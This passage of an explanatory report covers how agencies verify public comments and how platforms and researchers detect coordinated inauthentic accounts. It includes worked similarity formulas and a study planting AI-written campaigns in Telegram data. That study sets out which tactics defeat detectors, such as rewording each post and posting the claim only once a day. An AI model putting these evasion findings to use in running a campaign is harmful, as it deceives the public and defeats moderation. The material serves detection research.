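| Confirmation link sent by email | Someone with access to the address approved the comment | An extra step, and lost comments when people miss the message |
| Follow-up with a random sample | Roughly how many comments lacked consent, if enough people answer | Very little for most people, but some may find the contact intrusive |
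| Postcode or a question about the person's stake in the issue | Whether the sender claims a local connection | A small loss of privacy |
| Secure web form with a test for automated software | Whether a person probably completed the form | Difficulty for some disabled people and those with poor internet access |
| Proof of identity | Whether the sender matches a real, named person | Loss of anonymity, risk of data leaks, and exclusion of people without documents |

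Confirmation links are probably the best default for emailed comments, because they would stop most cases where a campaign uses someone's real name and address without asking. They would be less effective against someone who controls many email accounts. Following up with a random sample of commenters could catch some of the rest without adding a step to commenting. Ideally, an agency should do this within days, while people still remember what they sent and before officials vote.

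Even modest restrictions can shut people out. Ireland's Commissioner for Environmental Information, who rules on disputes over requests for environmental information, stopped accepting appeals by email in 2026 after receiving long, error-filled submissions written with AI. Appellants must now use a web form or the post. Internal messages obtained by TheStory.ie for *Commissioner for Environmental Information stops accepting appeals through email* (2026) show that staff worried about accessibility and about people who were not "tech savvy". One official pointed out that anybody could paste AI text into the form. The office already charged €50 per appeal, which makes flooding it expensive, but a similar fee for public comments would silence many of the people an agency most needs to hear from.

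Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaigner, told Planning Magazine that AI comments make all comments less credible, but that stricter checks discourage people from taking part. An official who has read about fake emails may start to dismiss real ones, particularly those from people who used AI because they find formal writing difficult.

Officials could not learn who had organised a campaign by checking the senders' identities. Even if all 20,000 senders in Southern California had shown a passport, the board would not have known who was paying Klink. Agencies could require firms that submit comments in bulk to name their clients and keep records of each person's consent. That would put most of the burden on the firms, and a resident writing alone would not have to prove anything.

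## How coordinated accounts are found from their behaviour

A social platform has more evidence of coordination than a public agency, which sees only what people send it. The platform records what every account posts, reposts and likes, and when, so it can look for groups of accounts that behave too much alike to be acting independently. Outside researchers do the same with public posts.

### From single accounts to groups

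The first detectors assessed each account separately, using features such as its age, profile and posting rate to estimate whether software was running it. Researchers proposed more than 230 of these bot detectors between 2010 and 2020, according to a review that Malkamäki and colleagues cite.

Automation is a poor guide to whether an account belongs to a campaign. Many bots openly post news or public announcements, and many campaigns pay people to run their accounts. Pacheco, Hui and colleagues (*Uncovering Coordinated Networks on Social Media*, 2020) checked the bot scores of coordinated Twitter accounts in three case studies, and in two of them most accounts looked human. *X under Musk's leadership* cites a study of the 2019 British election that found little correlation between bots and coordination, although other studies found a strong overlap.

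Some suspicious behaviour is visible only when accounts are viewed as a group. People change their usernames for many reasons, but in March 2017 Pacheco and colleagues saw 23 Twitter accounts take the same username within five days. The name had been in the news two years earlier over an offensive message to President Obama, and the researchers suspected somebody was trying to keep the persona active after complaints to Twitter.

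Facebook had already started looking for groups of accounts to fight spam. *CopyCatch* (2013) describes a system that found fraudulent Page Likes using only records of which users liked which pages and when. Cao, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks*, presented SynchroTrap, which looked for accounts that repeatedly did similar things at around the same time. The researchers, from Duke University and Facebook, wanted to catch hijacked accounts as well as fake ones. A hijacked account has a real person's profile and history, so checking its profile would probably not expose it. In one month on Facebook and Instagram, SynchroTrap uncovered more than two million malicious accounts.

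Researchers who bought likes from commercial "like farms" found that Facebook's defences worked poorly against farms that spread their likes over a longer period.

### Building a coordination network

Pacheco and colleagues set out a general procedure that many later studies have followed. It produces a coordination network, a graph in which a connection between two accounts means they behave more alike than independent accounts would. The procedure does not need training examples from known campaigns.

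1. The analyst guesses how a campaign might behave and chooses a trace, meaning a type of recorded action that would reveal it. For a campaign that promotes a website, the trace could be the links that accounts share. Other common traces are reposts, hashtags, pictures and posting times.
2. The analyst builds a table with a row for each account and a column for each item, such as a link, and counts how often each account used each item. Accounts with very few actions drop out, because one or two matches could easily be a coincidence.
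3. Each item receives a weight, which is lower the more accounts used it.
4. The analyst calculates how similar each pair of accounts is from their weighted rows.
5. The analyst discards all but the strongest connections.
6. Accounts that are still connected, directly or through other accounts, form a cluster, and a person then inspects it.

Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, write out the formulas for steps 3 and 4. Let N be the number of accounts, n(j) the number of accounts that used item j, and c(a, j) the number of times account a used it. The weight of an item, known as its inverse document frequency, is:

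weight(j) = ln(1 + N ÷ n(j))

Each count in the table is then multiplied by the weight of its item:

x(a, j) = c(a, j) × weight(j)

The similarity of accounts a and b is the cosine of the angle between their rows, with each sum taken over all items:

s(a, b) = Σ x(a, j) x(b, j) ÷ √[Σ x(a, j)² × Σ x(b, j)²]

It is 0 when two accounts have no items in common and 1 when they used the same items in the same proportions.

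The analyst also has to decide what counts as the same item. Twitter gave every uploaded picture its own web address, so addresses could not reveal copies. When Pacheco and colleagues studied the 2019 Hong Kong protests, they compared the colours in the pictures instead. They matched 59 uploads of essentially the same picture, including versions with different brightness or cropping. With this method they found three clusters, totalling 315 accounts, one supporting the protests and two opposing them.

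Step 5 has no standard cut-off. In the studies where Pacheco and colleagues filtered connections, they kept the strongest 0.5% or 1%. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (2025) also removed accounts that did not closely resemble many others. *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* (2024) tried many combinations of cut-offs and judged them by how densely connected the remaining groups were.

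### An example with five accounts

Suppose five accounts share six links. All five share Link 1, a major news story, and accounts C and D each share it three times. The table shows how often each account shared each link.

| | Link 1 | Link 2 | Link 3 | Link 4 | Link 5 | Link 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
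| D | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Accounts that shared it | 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Weight | 0.69 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the weights, C and D are the most similar pair. Their products sum to 3 × 3 = 9, and the squares in each row sum to 9 + 1 = 10, so their similarity is 9 ÷ 10 = 0.90. A and B score 3 ÷ √(3 × 4) = 0.87.

After weighting, C and D each have 3 × 0.69 = 2.08 for Link 1 and 1.79 for a link that nobody else shared, so their similarity falls to 4.32 ÷ 7.53 = 0.57. A and B keep most of their similarity because they both shared two less common links. Theirs is 3.62 ÷ √(3.62 × 5.19) = 0.84.

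| Pair | Similarity from counts alone | Similarity with weights |
|---|---|---|
| C and D | 0.90 | 0.57 |
| A and B | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| B and E | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| C and E, D and E | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| The other five pairs | 0.55 or less | 0.28 or less |

An analyst who kept only the strongest of the ten connections would suspect accounts C and D without the weights, but accounts A and B with them. The weighted result makes more sense, because all C and D have in common is a story that everybody shared.

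A looser cut-off of 0.60 would add E to the cluster through its connection with B. This connection is weak evidence, because E shared only two links, one of them the popular story. Requiring at least three shares would exclude E at step 2, and A and B would still be the closest pair after the weights were recalculated.

Similarity also depends on the formula used for the weight. Another common version, ln(N ÷ n(j)), gives a weight of zero to an item that everyone used, so C and D would have a similarity of 0.

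### Fans, activists and newsrooms

A rule that keeps the strongest 1% of connections between accounts will always flag some accounts, even when none are coordinating. Many of the groups it flags will be people with an innocent reason to behave alike.

The largest group that Pacheco and colleagues found on one day before the 2018 American midterm elections had 404 accounts, all posting through Backfire Trump, an app that sent messages to President Trump whenever someone died from gun violence. Its users presumably signed up because they wanted stricter gun laws. One of the smallest groups was a pair of accounts promoting a list of candidates endorsed by an animal welfare organisation.

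Similar or near-simultaneous posts can also come from accounts that aren't part of a deceptive campaign. Fans have organised to push hashtags into Twitter's trending topics since at least 2011 (Giglietto, Righetti and colleagues, *It Takes a Village to Manipulate the Media*). Newspapers with the same owner may post the same article within minutes, and readers who press a news site's share button can all send identical text. Ordinary sharing can also be very fast. In messages collected from 195 public Telegram channels, about one in ten forwards came within roughly two minutes of the original post (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026, *TeleTwin*).

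Fans and activists often do coordinate, so the algorithm is not necessarily wrong to label their behaviour coordinated, but its results do not show whether they are deceiving anyone. In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) call accounts in their data on the 2019 British election "coordinated" but avoid the term "inauthentic", because the data could not show whether the accounts were authentic.

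### Comparing accounts with chance

Weighting reduces the effect of popular items, but it does not remove the effect of how active each account is. Two people who each share hundreds of links about the same election will have many links in common even if they have never heard of each other. Pacheco and colleagues suggested comparing each pair's similarity with what chance would produce, and two members of the team later worked with Silva to develop a method for this.

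The idea is to list every share as an account and an item, then shuffle the items among the accounts. Each account keeps its number of shares and each item keeps its popularity, but any connection between particular accounts and particular items is now random. The analyst repeats the shuffle many times and counts how often it produces a similarity at least as high as the real one. Silva and colleagues use a faster approximation with B = 100,000 random draws. If β of them match or exceed the real similarity, the p-value is:

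p = (1 + β) ÷ (1 + B)

If 499 draws did so, p would be 500 ÷ 100,001, or about 0.005. A low p means that activity and popularity alone would rarely make two accounts so similar.

Whether a similarity score suggests coordination depends on how active the accounts are. In data on a Cuban operation, Silva and colleagues found two pairs of accounts whose hashtag similarity was about 0.74. For the less active pair, p was below 0.01, meaning that random pairs with the same activity would rarely be that similar. For the more active pair, p was above 0.9, so they were less similar than most random pairs with the same activity. Among equally active accounts, the typical similarity from chance rose from about 0.2 for those with ten hashtag uses to more than 0.9 for those with 500. A fixed similarity cut-off would therefore tend to flag people because they post a lot.

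A low p-value is also weaker evidence of coordination when an analyst tests many pairs. If chance alone determined who shared what, about 8,000 of 800,000 pairs would have a p-value below 0.01. Silva and colleagues do not correct for this, and use the p-values to rank accounts by suspicion rather than to declare any of them coordinated.

The method can also flag fans and activists who are acting independently. Shuffling assumes that anyone might share anything, but people stick to subjects they care about, so two strangers who support the same small cause could easily have a very low p-value. The comparison helps to rule out coincidence, but shared interests remain a possible explanation.

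### Links shared within a short time

Timing also helps distinguish coordination from shared interests. Many pages may post the same article in a day, but the same few pages are less likely to repeatedly post the same articles within seconds or minutes of each other unless they are coordinating.

Giglietto and colleagues applied this to Italian political news on Facebook before the 2018 general election and the 2019 European election. To set the time window, they took the 10% of links with the shortest gap between the first and second share, measured how long each took to collect half of its total shares, and used the median of these times.

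They then kept pages, groups and public profiles that had repeatedly shared the same news within the window, meaning more than four times for 2018 and more than three for 2019. This produced 24 networks with 82 members in 2018, and 92 networks with 606 members in 2019. Of the 116 networks, 73 had only two members.

Before the 2018 election, 39% of the stories that these networks shared in a coordinated way came from websites on fact-checkers' blacklists, compared with 5% of other stories. Before the 2019 election, the figures were 4.87% and 4.53%, so coordination had become a very weak sign of unreliable news. It was not a reliable sign of deception either. In 2018, 44% of the networks consisted of openly political pages, while 27% consisted of pages presented as non-political, such as entertainment pages.

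Researchers have used very different time windows to detect coordination. *How coordinated link sharing behavior and partisans' narrative framing fan the spread* describes a study that used a one-second window to find bots reposting the same messages and a one-minute window to find coordinated accounts in general. Pacheco and colleagues used a 30-minute window to find accounts promoting cryptocurrencies. A longer window catches slower campaigns but also includes more coincidences.

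Some campaigns show little unusual timing. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* found almost no rapid link sharing in Chinese and Iranian operations that Twitter identified in 2019, although later operations from both countries did show it. *Coordinated link sharing on Facebook* (2025) argues that posting times are too easy to change, so it looks for unusually regular patterns in how fast and how often pages share links. It tested this approach on 11.2 million posts from 16,169 popular pages.

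### Combining several traces

Two accounts may look only slightly suspicious on each of several traces. Suppose their p-values for reposts, hashtags and links are each 0.05. Taking the lowest value gives 0.05, while multiplying all three gives 0.000125. But multiplication is fully justified only if the traces are independent, and people who closely follow the same cause tend to match on all three.

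Silva and colleagues compared eight ways of combining these three traces to score each account. They tested each method on nine operations that Twitter had identified and on ordinary accounts that discussed similar topics at the same time. The method with the best average result multiplied across traces, and then across all the accounts that an account resembled. It averaged about 0.75 on a measure where 1 means that every campaign account ranks above every ordinary one and random ranking gives 0.5.

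The method with the best average score did much better on some operations than others. It scored 1.0 on a Venezuelan operation and 0.97 on the Cuban one, but only 0.34 on one of the Iranian operations, where ordinary accounts usually looked more coordinated than the campaign's own. The method also needed a minimum amount of activity, so it could rank only about half of the campaign accounts (4,937 of 9,822), and the scores exclude the rest. In another Iranian operation, it could rank just 227 of 2,519.

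Even so, comparing several traces can reveal groups that one trace would miss. *Israel-Hamas War on X* (2026) compared reposts, hashtags, links, vocabulary and images. The 11 main clusters it found contained 542 accounts, or 1.1% of the 49,333 that had any measured similarity to another account. The paper also cites evidence that influence campaigns often run several groups that overlap little and use different tactics. Pacheco and colleagues also found that reposts and links revealed separate clusters in posts about the White Helmets, a volunteer rescue organisation in Syria.

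### Sudden changes in behaviour

A change in an account's behaviour can also reveal that it is part of a campaign. Operators sometimes buy or revive an old account, use it quietly for a while and then switch it to a campaign. In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) tried to measure such changes directly.

They wrote each account's history as a string of symbols. T stands for a post, r for a repost, p for a reply and a dot for a pause, so "p.T.r" means that the account replied, paused, posted, paused again and reposted. A second string recorded what the posts contained, such as links or pictures. In the version that worked best on known influence operations, they cut each history wherever there was a pause of more than an hour and compared each session with the next, using file compression:

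distance = [C(s₁s₂) − min(C(s₁), C(s₂))] ÷ max(C(s₁), C(s₂))

C is the size of a string after compression, and s₁s₂ is the two sessions joined. If the second session repeats the patterns of the first, joining them adds little to the compressed size, so the distance is small. The researchers summarised each account's distances in 20 numbers and trained a program to classify accounts by their resemblance to labelled examples.

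Most people's behaviour changed moderately from session to session. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed drastically. Accounts in the same campaign tended to change in similar ways, but these patterns differed between campaigns.

Across 32 campaigns, the new method averaged an F1 score of 0.88. F1 combines the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign with the share of campaign accounts found, and a perfect score is 1. Methods based on reposts, hashtags and posting times scored 0.53, 0.56 and 0.76. But on a separate network of 1,140 bots that shared much of the same content, the repost and timing methods both scored 0.99, and the new method scored 0.94.

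The comparison favours the new method because Ariyarathne and colleagues tested each account after training the program on all the others, so the training data nearly always included labelled members of the same campaign. The older methods can work without any labelled accounts. The result is good evidence that behaviour change can help find the remaining members of a known campaign, but weaker evidence that it can find a new one. Repetitive behaviour can also be innocent, as with the Fox News account, which looked automated.

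### What only the platform can see

Outside researchers mostly work with public posts. A platform also has records of the devices and internet addresses its users log in from, the phone numbers and recovery emails they gave, who manages each page, and which card was used to pay for an advertisement. It can use these records to connect accounts that never post the same thing, and to find a network before it posts anything, for example when hundreds of new accounts log in from the same small set of addresses.

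Payments can reveal a lot about a sponsor. The Internet Research Agency paid for some of its 2016 Facebook advertisements in roubles, which viewers could not have known. Cards and bank accounts are also harder to replace than usernames, although an operator can pay through a middleman.

Private records produce false positives too. A family may share a tablet, a mobile network may route thousands of customers through one internet address, and a marketing agency may manage 50 honest businesses' pages from one office. Operators can also disguise their location, as the Iranian network did by using American and Canadian addresses. Several weak signals together are therefore more useful than any one alone. If 30 supposed residents of different American cities share a phone, a payment card and a posting schedule, there are few innocent explanations.

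Platforms have good reasons not to share login and payment records, including users' privacy and the risk of showing operators how they were caught. But public data has also become harder to get. Giglietto and colleagues relied on CrowdTangle, a Facebook research tool that Meta closed in 2024.

### Why most flagged accounts can be innocent

Suppose a platform has a million accounts and 1,000 of them are coordinated. Its detector catches 95% of the coordinated accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others.

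| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated accounts | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Other accounts | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,940 flagged accounts, 950 are coordinated, so about 9% of the flags are correct. The other 9,990 are false positives. They outnumber the correct flags because there are so many more ordinary accounts than coordinated ones that 1% of the ordinary accounts is more than 95% of the coordinated ones.

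In general, if r is the share of all accounts that are coordinated, s the share of these that the detector catches, and f the share of other accounts that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flagged accounts that are coordinated = s × r ÷ [s × r + f × (1 − r)]

For half of the flagged accounts to be coordinated, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,050 ordinary accounts. For 90%, the limit would be about one in 9,500.

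This problem is often missed in tests because they include far too many campaign accounts. On a test set of 1,000 coordinated and 1,000 ordinary accounts, the same detector would flag 950 coordinated accounts and 10 ordinary ones, so about 99% of the accounts it flagged would be coordinated. Ariyarathne and colleagues also used equal numbers, and their method classified about 88% of the accounts correctly. If it misclassified coordinated and ordinary accounts at the same rate, it would wrongly flag nearly 120,000 accounts on the imaginary platform, and fewer than 1% of those it flagged would be coordinated.

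A detector like this can still be useful as a first step. Suppose a second check, perhaps of login records, confirms 90% of the coordinated accounts and 1% of the false positives. That leaves 855 coordinated accounts and about 100 others, so nearly 90% of the remaining accounts are coordinated. The calculation assumes the two checks make unrelated mistakes. A second check based on hashtags would do much worse if the first had flagged a group of activists for sharing the same links, because activists share hashtags too. This is one reason platforms combine different kinds of evidence and have people investigate a network before removing it.

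### Why takedowns are poor ground truth

To test a detector, researchers need accounts they already know to be coordinated or not. They usually treat the accounts in a platform's takedown as coordinated, and compare them with other accounts that used the same hashtags around the same time. The nine operations, the 32 campaigns and a set of 26 in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity* all came from takedowns Twitter published.

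Antonakaki and Ioannidis point out that such labels are incomplete and favour what platforms can already detect. A campaign that Twitter never noticed is either missing from the data or included among the ordinary accounts. If a new detector finds a campaign among the ordinary accounts, the test will count that correct detection as a false positive. A detector that only repeats Twitter's own methods may score very well.

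The labels also depend on policy. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* notes that Meta designed its definition of CIB primarily for enforcement. Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, conclude that Meta has since narrowed the definition so much that some activities that once counted as CIB can stay on the platform. The same behaviour could therefore be labelled differently in different years.

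Even a correct label shows only that an account belonged to an operation, not which other accounts it worked with. Twitter may have connected some accounts through devices or logins that researchers cannot see, which could help explain why a method based on public posts did so badly on one Iranian operation. Takedowns also erase evidence. When Facebook removed a page, it also disappeared from CrowdTangle, so Giglietto and colleagues could not rule out having missed entire networks.

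Ariyarathne and colleagues found that most of the ordinary accounts in their data had not posted consistently during the weeks when the campaigns were active. A detector tested on such data could partly be learning to tell busy accounts from quiet ones, so on a real platform it might flag anyone who posts a lot.

Researchers can find more campaigns by starting from known ones. *A workflow to detect monitor and update lists* (2023) began with 435 accounts that earlier studies had identified as coordinated, followed their most successful posts, and looked for new accounts that coordinated to share the same material. This method can track a network as it replaces its accounts, but it is unlikely to find a campaign unconnected to the original list.

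Researchers can also check suspicious clusters by hand, as Pacheco and colleagues did, though this shows only whether accounts were flagged correctly, not how many the method missed. To measure both, Antonakaki and Ioannidis inserted their own AI-written campaigns into real Telegram data, so they knew exactly which messages belonged to those campaigns. But they could test detectors only on the kinds of campaign they had thought of, and the real messages may have included campaigns that nobody had found.

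## What happens to detection when AI rewrites every message

Most detection methods look for repetition, such as accounts sharing the same link or hashtag, or posting in the same minute. A language model can remove much of that repetition by writing a different version of a message for each account. Antonakaki and Ioannidis measured how much this matters in their TeleTwin study by planting AI-written campaigns in real Telegram data.

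### Planted campaigns in real data

The real data came from 195 public Telegram channels, which posted 1.07 million messages between March and August 2025. The researchers chose channels in English or Russian that covered the war in Gaza and the conflict between Israel and Iran. Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers, so the researchers looked for suspicious channels rather than suspicious users.

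Each planted campaign had 5, 10 or 20 invented channels. A language model wrote their posts in the style of real channels. As cover, ten posts a day were ordinary comments on that day's headlines. In most campaigns, each channel also had four posts a day promoting a fictional claim. Some claims were specific, such as that an invented relief group was diverting aid convoys. Others were vague rumours, such as that a new humanitarian corridor would open. The researchers never posted any of this to Telegram.

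The researchers varied how the channels presented the claim. In some campaigns, all the channels posted identical text. In others, each channel reworded the claim or wrote in its own distinctive voice, or some channels posted in Russian and others in English. The channels posted within five minutes of one another or over six hours, with or without a shared link. Some campaigns ran during a calm fortnight in July and others during the first two weeks of the Iran-Israel war in June. The researchers tested 20 combinations and generated each one three times.

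### Five detectors

| Detector | What links two channels |
|---|---|
| Copied text | The same text within an hour, not counting Telegram's labelled forwards |
| Shared links | The same link within an hour |
| Timing | Posts in the same two-minute periods more often than the channels' activity would predict |
| Similar wording | Posts within six hours that share many words and two-word phrases |
| Similar meaning | Posts within six hours with a semantic similarity of at least 0.85 |

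Semantic similarity is a score for how close two texts are in meaning, even when their words or languages differ. A language model converts each post into a long list of numbers, and posts with similar meanings get similar lists. The detector then compares the lists using the same cosine formula that other methods use to compare accounts by the links they share. The model in this study handles English and Russian together, so it can match a post with its translation.

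News channels that cover the same events inevitably publish similar posts. In early tests, large real channels looked more suspicious than the planted ones, so the researchers adjusted the number of matches for how much each channel posts:

connection(i, j) = matches between i and j ÷ √(posts by i × posts by j)

A channel's score is the sum of its five strongest connections, and the detector ranks all the channels by score.

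### How to score a ranking

Suppose three of ten channels belong to a campaign, and a detector ranks them first, third and sixth. The study measured the quality of such a ranking in three ways.

- **ROC-AUC** is the chance that a randomly chosen campaign channel ranks above a randomly chosen ordinary one. Here there are 3 × 7 = 21 possible pairs, and the campaign channel ranks higher in 17 of them, so the score is 0.81. Random ranking gives about 0.5.
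- **Average precision** looks at the list down to each campaign channel in turn and takes the share of channels so far that belong to the campaign. The shares are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, which average 0.72.
- **Precision among the top channels** is the share of the highest-ranked channels that belong to the campaign, counting as many channels as the campaign has. Two of the top three do, so the score is 0.67.

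An analyst with time to check only a few channels should care most about the last measure.

### What rewording defeats

The table shows the ROC-AUC for 10 of the 20 combinations. Except where noted in the table, each campaign had ten channels, and each channel posted the claim four times a day.

| Campaign | Copied text | Shared links | Timing | Similar wording | Similar meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
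| Same text, within five minutes | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, within five minutes | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours | 0.41 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours, shared link | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Half in Russian, over six hours | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Reworded, over six hours, five channels | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
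| Reworded, over six hours, during the war | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Vague claim, reworded, over six hours | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| Vague claim, reworded, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.94 |
| Vague claim, own voice, one post a day | 0.42 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

The detectors for copied text, shared links and timing each worked well against one kind of campaign and were close to useless against the rest. The copied-text detector ranked channels perfectly when the campaign's channels all posted the same words, but scored 0.36 to 0.53 when they did not. Some scores fell below 0.5 because real channels occasionally repeat one another's text, so they ranked above campaign channels that never did.

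Detection based on similar wording was less affected by rewriting, since even a reworded story about an invented relief group has to name the group. It worked less well when the campaign was small, the claim was vague, or the war filled the channels with similar news.

Matching posts by meaning detected all 18 kinds of campaign that posted the claim four times a day. Precision among the top-ranked channels never fell below 0.87, and writing half the posts in Russian made no difference. Rewording therefore defeats the older detectors but does not hide the claim a campaign keeps repeating.

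### Why quiet campaigns disappear

When each channel promoted the claim only once a day, ranking channels by similar meaning still gave a ROC-AUC of 0.94 for the reworded campaign and 0.87 for the one in which each channel used its own voice. But average precision fell to 0.32 and 0.18, and precision among the top ten channels fell to 0.10 and 0.03. Across three generated versions of each campaign, the top-ten lists contained 3 campaign channels out of 30 for the reworded campaign and 1 out of 30 for the other, about as many as random selection would have found.

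A ROC-AUC of 0.94 sounds much better than this because it averages over all of the roughly 195 ordinary channels. It still means that about 12 of them (6%) rank above a typical campaign channel, enough to fill the top ten.

The scoring formula explains most of the drop. Suppose each channel's version of the claim matches every other channel's, and none of the cover posts match anything. A channel that posts the claim four times a day publishes 14 posts in total, so each connection is 4 ÷ 14 = 0.29, and the five strongest add up to 1.43. The campaign is easy to see at that score, because the median among 100 real channels in the first week of July was 0.14, and a tenth of them scored above 0.44.

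A channel that posts the claim once a day publishes 11 posts, so each connection is 1 ÷ 11 = 0.09 and the channel's score is 0.45. Even if the detector recognises every match, that score is about the same as those of the most similar tenth of real channels.

Both quiet campaigns promoted vague claims, so the study does not show how well a quiet campaign with a specific claim would hide. A campaign that wants people to act together eventually has to name a place, a date or a target, which would probably make its posts easier to match. Posting less is also a drawback for the operator, because ten quiet channels publish 140 posts about the claim over two weeks, while ten loud ones publish 560.

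### Who gets flagged by mistake

An analyst could catch more of a quiet campaign by lowering the score at which the detector flags a channel. Antonakaki and Ioannidis lowered it until the detector caught 80% of each campaign's channels. When the detector compared messages by meaning, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels for the loud campaigns, but 16.6% for the quiet campaign in which channels used their own voices. At that rate, about 32 of every 40 flagged channels would have nothing to do with the quiet campaign.

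The detector made more mistakes with some political communities than with others. It flagged 30% of "alternative geopolitics" channels, 29% of channels that collect open-source intelligence about the wars, and 27% of those aligned with Iran. It flagged 16% of pro-Russian channels, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. Channels that relay the same news agencies or echo one another were at greatest risk. Some state-aligned outlets may really coordinate, but those that do so openly are not part of a deceptive campaign.

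A different detector would put different people at risk of being wrongly flagged. During the war, checking for similar wording flagged five of the eight Israeli channels (62.5%) and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. The Israeli figure could easily change with a few more channels. Even so, a platform that checked only its overall error rate could miss that most of its mistakes affected one side of a conflict.

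### When AI writes the background too

TeleTwin takes its name from a simulation, or "digital twin", of the Telegram channels. A single language model generated posts for 100 channels, using each channel's past posts as a guide, while the simulation replayed real messages from 20 state-affiliated channels. The simulation followed the daily rise and fall of attention to the conflict fairly well. Every detector failed when TeleTwin added campaigns to the simulation.

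Matching messages by similar meaning had found the reworded campaign perfectly in the real data, but its ROC-AUC in two runs of the simulation was 0.61 and 0.58. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, it had to flag more than half of the ordinary ones. This was mainly because the simulated channels sounded too much alike. They all used the same model to react to the same headlines, and their median score was 6.1, about 40 times the real figure. The campaign channels also published about 45 cover posts a day instead of 10, which would have made them harder to find even among real channels.

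The result may be an early warning for real platforms, where more and more ordinary users write with AI. But real users have different opinions and use different models and instructions, so their posts are unlikely to become as uniform as those in the simulation. The more immediate lesson is for researchers who test detectors against simulated swarms, as Schroeder and colleagues recommend. TeleTwin shows that a good detector can fail such a test because the simulated public is unrealistic.

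In some runs, the simulated channels could also see the campaign's posts. They rarely forwarded these posts, but they wrote their own posts repeating the claims. In the two runs with a reworded campaign, 15 ordinary channels published 46 such posts in one run and 31 in the other. No channel did so when it couldn't see the campaign. These results are weak evidence of how real people would respond, because a language model tends to write about whatever text it is shown.

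The similar-meaning detector flagged 11 of those 15 channels in each run. Antonakaki and Ioannidis conclude that channels influenced by a campaign are among those most likely to be mistaken for members. This is weak evidence, because a detector that flagged over half of all ordinary channels would be expected to flag about eight of the 15 anyway. The concern is still reasonable, especially for mobilisation, because people who join a cause repeat its claims, and a successful campaign's real supporters will therefore resemble its fake ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis suggest using account history and the direction of influence to tell them apart, since a fake account usually promotes a claim before the people it persuades do.

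### What the test leaves out

The planted campaigns were simpler than many real ones. Their channels were new, while real operators can buy old accounts. Meta removed about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts created in Pakistan, which it believed someone was storing for later use. The planted campaigns also did not change tactics in response to detection, and one language model wrote all their posts.

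The study also tested each detector separately instead of combining their signals. The semantic detector used a small, fairly old model, and a newer one might match meanings better. The study used only public posts, so the results do not show whether a company with login and payment records would have found the same campaigns.

Telegram is unusual because it moderates little, publishes no data on takedowns, and has channels that work differently from accounts on Facebook or X. The exact scores may not apply to those platforms, but copied text and timing are probably weak signals there too, because campaigns can reword and stagger posts anywhere.

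### Detectors for AI writing and AI-run accounts

Platforms can also look for signs that AI wrote the posts or runs the account. Two common tools, GLTR and Fast-DetectGPT, use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, because AI tends to choose likelier words than people do. Short posts contain few words to measure. In TeleTwin, a trained classifier could tell simulated posts from real ones with a ROC-AUC of 0.96, but the simulated posts used to train and test it came from the same model.

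Even a perfect test for AI writing would not identify a deceptive campaign. Many people use AI to translate or polish sincere messages, and some campaigns pay people to write theirs. In an earlier paper, *Detecting Synthetic Political Narratives in Cross-Platform Social Media Discourse* (2026), Antonakaki and Ioannidis judged sets of messages instead of single texts, looking for messages that were unusually similar in meaning, repeated the same rhetoric and appeared together around major events.

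Some detectors use writing as one clue about who runs an account. *TRACE-Bot* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined profile data with the order in which accounts posted, reposted and replied, and with the scores that two AI-text detectors, GLTR and Fast-DetectGPT, gave their posts. The system correctly classified 98.46% of accounts in Fox8-23, a data set built around a real network of AI-run Twitter accounts, and 97.50% in BotSim-24, which came from a simulation.

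These scores probably overstate how well the system would work on a new campaign. Wang and colleagues randomly assigned 60% of the accounts to training, 20% to tuning and 20% to the final test, so accounts from the same network appeared in both training and testing. If one operator gave the accounts similar names and biographies, the system could recognise the rest of that network without learning anything general about AI-run accounts.

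The human accounts in Fox8-23 also came from four older data sets, all from 2019 or earlier. A system can learn to tell the sources apart, for example by when accounts were created, and doing so would raise its score on a random split. The results for each kind of data make this a serious concern.

| Data the system used | Accuracy on Fox8-23 | Accuracy on BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 98.46% | 97.50% |
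| Profiles only | 98.46% | 99.00% |
| Order of posts, reposts and replies only | 88.16% | 55.00% |
| AI-writing scores only | 82.24% | 79.50% |

Using profiles alone worked as well as the full system on one data set and better on the other. Using AI-writing scores worked much worse, and the results on Fox8-23 imply that this method wrongly flagged about a quarter of the human accounts.

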